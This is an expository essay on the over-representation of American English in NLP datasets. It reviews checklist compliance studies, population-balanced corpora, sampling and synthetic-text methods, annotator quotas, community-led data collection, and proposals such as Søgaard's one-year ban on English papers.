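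Authors who answer "no" to a question that applies to their paper are supposed to explain why. In the main conference papers, 45% of these explanations were missing or no more than ten words long. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that length is a crude test, since ten words can be enough. Contradictions are clearer evidence of carelessness. In 15.5% of the main conference checklists, authors answered "no" to a general question, such as whether they had used or created any data or software, and then "yes" to a question that depended on it.

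The researchers also found that authors answered "yes" much less often to the questions about annotators than to most others. That is weaker evidence of neglect, because many papers have no annotators to describe.

Jinnath and Zhao suggest rejecting blank explanations in the checklist and closing the follow-up questions when authors answer "no" to the general one. For geography, the ACL could add a compulsory list of countries with "unknown" as an option. This would take a minute, so it would be much less likely than a full data statement to deter newcomers. Researchers could also audit the published checklists. Jinnath and Zhao linked most of the "yes" answers to the passages that authors cited as evidence, so others could check how many of those passages name the annotators' country.

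### Matching a corpus to population

Documentation reveals a skew without changing it. Dunn and Adams tried to correct the skew itself by removing text from over-represented countries. For each country, they estimated how many people use a given language online:

online users of the language = population × share with internet access × language's share of the country's online text

A country's share of this worldwide total became its target share of the corpus. Their program repeatedly removed 1,000 words from the country furthest above its target until the corpus was small enough. It left at least a million words for any country that started with more than that.

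Here is the calculation for three invented countries and a corpus of 1,000 million words.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 200 million | 100 million |
| Share with internet access | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| English share of online text | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Online users of English | 90 million | 60 million | 50 million |
| Target share | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Words available | 1,600 million | 300 million | 100 million |
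| Share before sampling | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Words after sampling | 600 million | 300 million | 100 million |
| Share after sampling | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The program removes text only from A, because only A exceeds its target. B reaches its target exactly. C doubles its share but remains below half its target, because the program can't add text and C has just 100 million words. Matching all three targets would mean cutting the corpus to 400 million words, one-fifth of its original size.

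Dunn and Adams made three English corpora of about 2 billion words each instead of applying this method to English as a whole. English is so common online in countries such as Russia and the Netherlands that their rule would have left too little text from countries where most people speak it as a first language. The first corpus covers six mainly English-speaking countries, the second places such as India and Nigeria where English has a long-established role, and the third the rest of the world. A developer who wants one balanced English corpus still has to decide how to weight the three.

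The results do not always follow population either. Ireland and the United States have almost equal shares of the first corpus, although the United States has more than 60 times as many people. A shortage of American text cannot explain this, because Dunn and Adams also released a separate American corpus of more than a billion words. In the second corpus, Singapore has 19% of the words and Nigeria only 8%. A shortage of Nigerian text is a likely explanation. The target shares are also out of date, because they use internet access figures from a 2011 United Nations publication.

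To see whether balancing made a difference, the researchers compared their corpora with an ordinary web corpus. They ranked the words in each corpus by frequency and measured how well their rankings matched the web corpus's, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The corpus from mainly English-speaking countries scored 0.71, and the one that includes India and Nigeria scored 0.61. This fits the view that ordinary web text is closer to American and British English.

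A second test gave a different picture. The researchers trained a program on each corpus to place words with similar uses close together, then compared the ten nearest neighbours of 1,000 common words. By this measure, the corpus with India and Nigeria was slightly closer to ordinary web text (0.21) than the one from mainly English-speaking countries (0.19). Scores of about 0.2 mean that the lists shared roughly three words out of ten. (The paper says two, but that would give a score of 0.11.)

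These tests show that the balanced corpora differ from ordinary web text, but not that they produce better systems for Indians or Nigerians. A more useful experiment would train two otherwise identical models on the same amount of text, one from a balanced corpus and one from an unbalanced corpus, and compare their mistakes for each country.

### Training on more varieties of English

Developers can show a model the scarce text more often instead of discarding American text. One method, square-root sampling, draws from each group in proportion to the square root of its size. If a developer has 1 million American texts and 10,000 Nigerian ones, the Nigerian texts make up about 1% of the total. The square roots of those counts are 1,000 and 100, so with this method Nigerian texts would make up about 9% of what the model sees.

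This uses all the available sources but repeats the scarce ones. If the model were trained on about a million texts in total, each Nigerian text would appear about nine times. Repetition adds no new vocabulary, topics or writers, and a model may memorise particular texts instead of learning the variety. In the invented corpus above, country C's text would have to appear two and a half times for a 1,000-million-word corpus to match every target.

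Other methods adjust training to favour whichever group the model currently serves worst. Søgaard (2022), in *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, points out that these methods follow the philosopher John Rawls's idea that inequality can be acceptable if it benefits the worst-off, rather than aiming for equality. A change that raised accuracy from 80% to 81% for Nigerian English and from 90% to 98% for American English would count as an improvement even though it widened the gap. Whether this is a problem depends on the kind of fairness one wants. The change helps a Nigerian user who needs a correct answer, but it may not help one who competes with Americans for the same job.

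Software can also generate the missing text. The rules in Multi-VALUE could turn an American training set into 50 other varieties at almost no cost, and the labels would carry over. But some of the resulting sentences are unnatural, and the rules leave out vocabulary. A language model could supply some of that vocabulary, but it might exaggerate a variety into caricature, as GPT-4 did when imitating Singlish. A model trained on such text might interpret speakers more accurately but give replies that sound more insulting. Developers could reduce this risk by using synthetic text only to train comprehension and by having native speakers check samples.

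More varied real text has already improved Jurgens and colleagues' language identification program and Google's MuRIL. But MuRIL also learned more Indian stereotypes, so after adding local text, developers should test how a model portrays people as well as its accuracy.

### Recruiting annotators by group

A dataset can contain text from the right countries but be labelled by people elsewhere. One remedy is to set a quota for each group of annotators and keep each group's answers separate.

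Suppose six people in Britain and six in Pakistan judge a post containing the short form of "Pakistani" that is a slur in Britain. Five of the British annotators and none of the Pakistani annotators call it offensive. A majority vote would label the post "not offensive" by seven to five. If the dataset records each country's votes separately, a British forum can remove the post and a Pakistani one can leave it up.

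If three annotators label each of 10,000 posts, they make 30,000 judgements, which takes 125 hours at 15 seconds each. Six annotators in each of five countries would need 1,250 hours. At 20 Canadian dollars an hour, the cost would rise from $2,500 to $25,000. It would be cheaper to use the full quotas only for a sample of posts, find the kinds of post on which annotators from different countries disagree, and spend the rest of the money on those.

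Quotas also depend on sorting people correctly. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) recruited 104 people through Prolific at 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. Half had personal experience of the subject they were to judge (immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality) and half were supposed to have none. When the researchers asked everyone directly, seven people in the second group reported such experience, including five of the 12 recruited as outsiders on religion. The screening questions for that subject were narrower than the later question, so they let through people with other relevant experience.

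The participants were born in 23 countries, but all lived in Canada or the United States. A quota based on birthplace can therefore look international without including anyone who lives in Lagos or Karachi. A quota based on residence would solve that problem, but not the one Bhatt and colleagues met in India, where educated annotators may have known too little about caste to judge stereotypes about it. The best grouping depends on the task. Annotators' country and age may matter most for slang, and their caste for insults about caste.

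Reporting results separately for each group also requires enough annotators in each group. With six annotators per country, one unusual person shifts a country's result by 17 percentage points. Dataset makers should publish the individual judgements so that users can see how reliable each result is, provided that the annotators consent and the data do not identify them.

### Local collection, ownership and pay

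Local researchers can often find or collect data that outsiders would miss. For the human-compiled part of AtlasNLP, contributors from countries such as Nigeria, Peru and Ethiopia searched regional archives and the ACL Anthology for datasets about countries they knew. They found datasets explicitly about 192 of 197 countries, while an automated search of the Anthology produced about nine times as many entries but covered only 158 countries. The comparison favours the contributors, who looked for up to five datasets per country and searched more places. Even so, it shows that an international team with local knowledge can find data that a search of the field's main archive misses.

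Masakhane, the grassroots organisation for African-language research, applies the same principle to making data. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto et al., 2020) describes how it invited translators, speakers and other volunteers to do research alongside engineers. Some contributors had no formal training in the field. The project produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and speakers evaluated the output for about a third of them. The results show that this approach is feasible on a large scale, but not whether it produces better data than paying professional translators.

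Masakhane concentrates on African languages, so its work does not directly correct the shortage of African English data. Its method would transfer easily to English, though. Nigerian speakers could choose which situations to record, decide what counts as a correct transcript and test the finished system. Their involvement matters because an outsider may mistake a normal Nigerian English expression for an error and "correct" it.

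Steven Bird, a linguist who works with Indigenous communities in Australia, raises a more basic objection in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020). He argues that technologists often treat Indigenous languages as data they can simply take, bypassing the people with authority over that knowledge, and may repeat the treatment that endangered the languages. On this view, making a dataset larger or documenting it better does not solve the problem if the community never wanted the dataset. Researchers should first ask what the community wants, and accept that the answer may not involve collecting data.

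The argument is strongest for small communities with a history of exploitation. It applies less directly to Nigeria or India, where millions of people publish in English and no single authority could speak for them. But many speakers of African American English or Aboriginal English have similar reasons for distrust, and better recognition of their speech could also make them easier to surveil.

Consent is hardest to obtain for web text. The reviewers in the hypothetical Nigerian dataset wrote for other diners, and nobody asked their permission to train a program on the reviews. Consent is easier to obtain for speech recordings because the collector has contact with each speaker and can explain who will own the recordings, whether companies may use them and how to withdraw.

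The ACL's checklist includes a question on whether annotators' pay is adequate for their country of residence. By that standard, a project could pay people in Lagos much less than people in Toronto for identical work. If it paid everyone the Toronto rate, a fixed budget would buy fewer Nigerian judgements. Contributors to the human-compiled part of AtlasNLP were unpaid, but those who completed an agreed amount of work became co-authors. Co-authorship benefits a student who wants an academic career much more than a taxi driver whose speech a company needs.

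Local work also needs steady funding to last. Tint recommends grants and fellowships for researchers from under-represented places but says that existing schemes are often short-term, underfunded or limited to particular regions. *The State of Multilingual AI* found a slight rise in authors from African universities at leading conferences, but the rise was tiny compared with the thousands of authors from elsewhere. Funders could judge a scheme by whether its researchers still produce and maintain datasets several years after the grant ends.

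### Should the ACL restrict research on English?

New datasets make little difference if researchers keep using the old ones. Søgaard argues that they do so in large part for reputation. The best-known rankings of systems use English tests, so researchers need good English results to be noticed. Søgaard considers a shortage of text a poor excuse, because at least 100 languages have 40 gigabytes of text available, the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

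Søgaard also uses a small simulation to argue that inequality can reinforce itself. A company starts with 55 users, five of them from a minority group, and trains its program on their data. At each step up to 20 new people join, and a group gains users faster if the program works better for it. The accuracy gap between the groups widens over time. The simulation used artificial data and a company that never tried to collect more data from the minority, so it shows only how a gap could grow.

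Borrowing from climate policy, Søgaard suggests three measures that the ACL could take:

- **A cap with trading.** The ACL would limit the number of English models or papers, or the use of unrepresentative annotators, and give laboratories allowances that they could sell to each other.
- **A tax.** Authors who worked on English would pay higher conference fees, lose points in review or become ineligible for awards.
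- **A temporary ban.** For one year, the ACL's annual meeting, or all of its main conferences, would reject papers on English without review.

Søgaard considers the ban the simplest and least intrusive option because it needs no permanent bureaucracy, and expects researchers to adapt quickly. The ACL did not adopt the ban.

Søgaard answers two objections in a footnote. Authors could evade a ban by running English datasets through translation software, but Søgaard thinks many would use or create genuine data, because reviewers know the faults of translated data. Students might suffer more than professors from losing a year, so the ACL could give each institution a small allowance for English papers.

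A ban would probably bring less benefit than it seems. Søgaard describes 702 papers on other languages or with better annotator pools, the number of papers ACL 2022 accepted, as a big step forward. But Søgaard also estimates that about a third of research at leading conferences already concerns other languages, so a ban would change at most about 470 papers. It would also have to attract that many good replacements.

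A ban could worsen the skew within English. It would block a dataset of Nigerian English as well as another study of American news, and stop much of the research on how systems treat different English speakers. In the 2021 sample from *Square One Bias in NLP*, five of the six papers in the ethics track used only English. About half the authors at the annual meeting now seem to be in China, so many authors would probably turn to Chinese, which already has plenty of data. A limit on unrepresentative annotators or user groups would better address the skew within English, although the ACL would first need to know who the annotators were.

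Isbister, Carlsson and Sahlgren (2021), in *Should we Stop Training More Monolingual Models, and Simply Use Machine Translation*, had argued for nearly the opposite a year earlier. They recommended translating text from languages with little data into English and using the strong English models that already exist, which they considered more effective and better for the environment. If developers followed this advice, even more people would depend on English systems, and any American bias in those systems would reach users who do not speak English.

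### Citations and reviewing

Gentler incentives, such as citation diversity statements, would leave authors free to study whatever they like. In these short passages, authors describe the makeup of the researchers they cite, usually by gender or ethnicity and sometimes by country. The statements are more common in fairness research, but Tint recommends them to researchers in other areas because they might make a field more welcoming.

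Tint did not test whether the statements change anyone's behaviour. They could encourage authors to look beyond the American papers they already know, or just to add a few token references. They are also hard to write accurately, because authors would often have to guess gender or ethnicity from names. Countries are easier to identify, since most papers print affiliations. If a conference introduced the statements, researchers could compare its reference lists from before and after the change with those of a similar conference that did not introduce them.

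Reviewers probably influence authors' choice of data more than citations do. A reviewer may reject a dataset of Kenyan English as too narrow but accept a similar American one as being about English in general. ACL Rolling Review's guidelines already tell reviewers not to object merely because a paper tests a language other than English, since results from English alone may not generalise either. The ACL could extend this advice to varieties of English and to populations. Reviewers would then treat findings about Kenyan speakers as of general interest, and ask authors who used only American data how far their results apply elsewhere.

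This would take almost no effort, but reviewers might ignore it, as many authors pay little attention to the checklist. The ACL would need to check whether it worked, and existing methods may not be precise enough for that. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) studies whether reviews are biased by the language a paper is about, but its rules count Scots, Australian and Indian English as "English". A study that separated these varieties could show whether papers on Indian English face objections that papers on American English do not.
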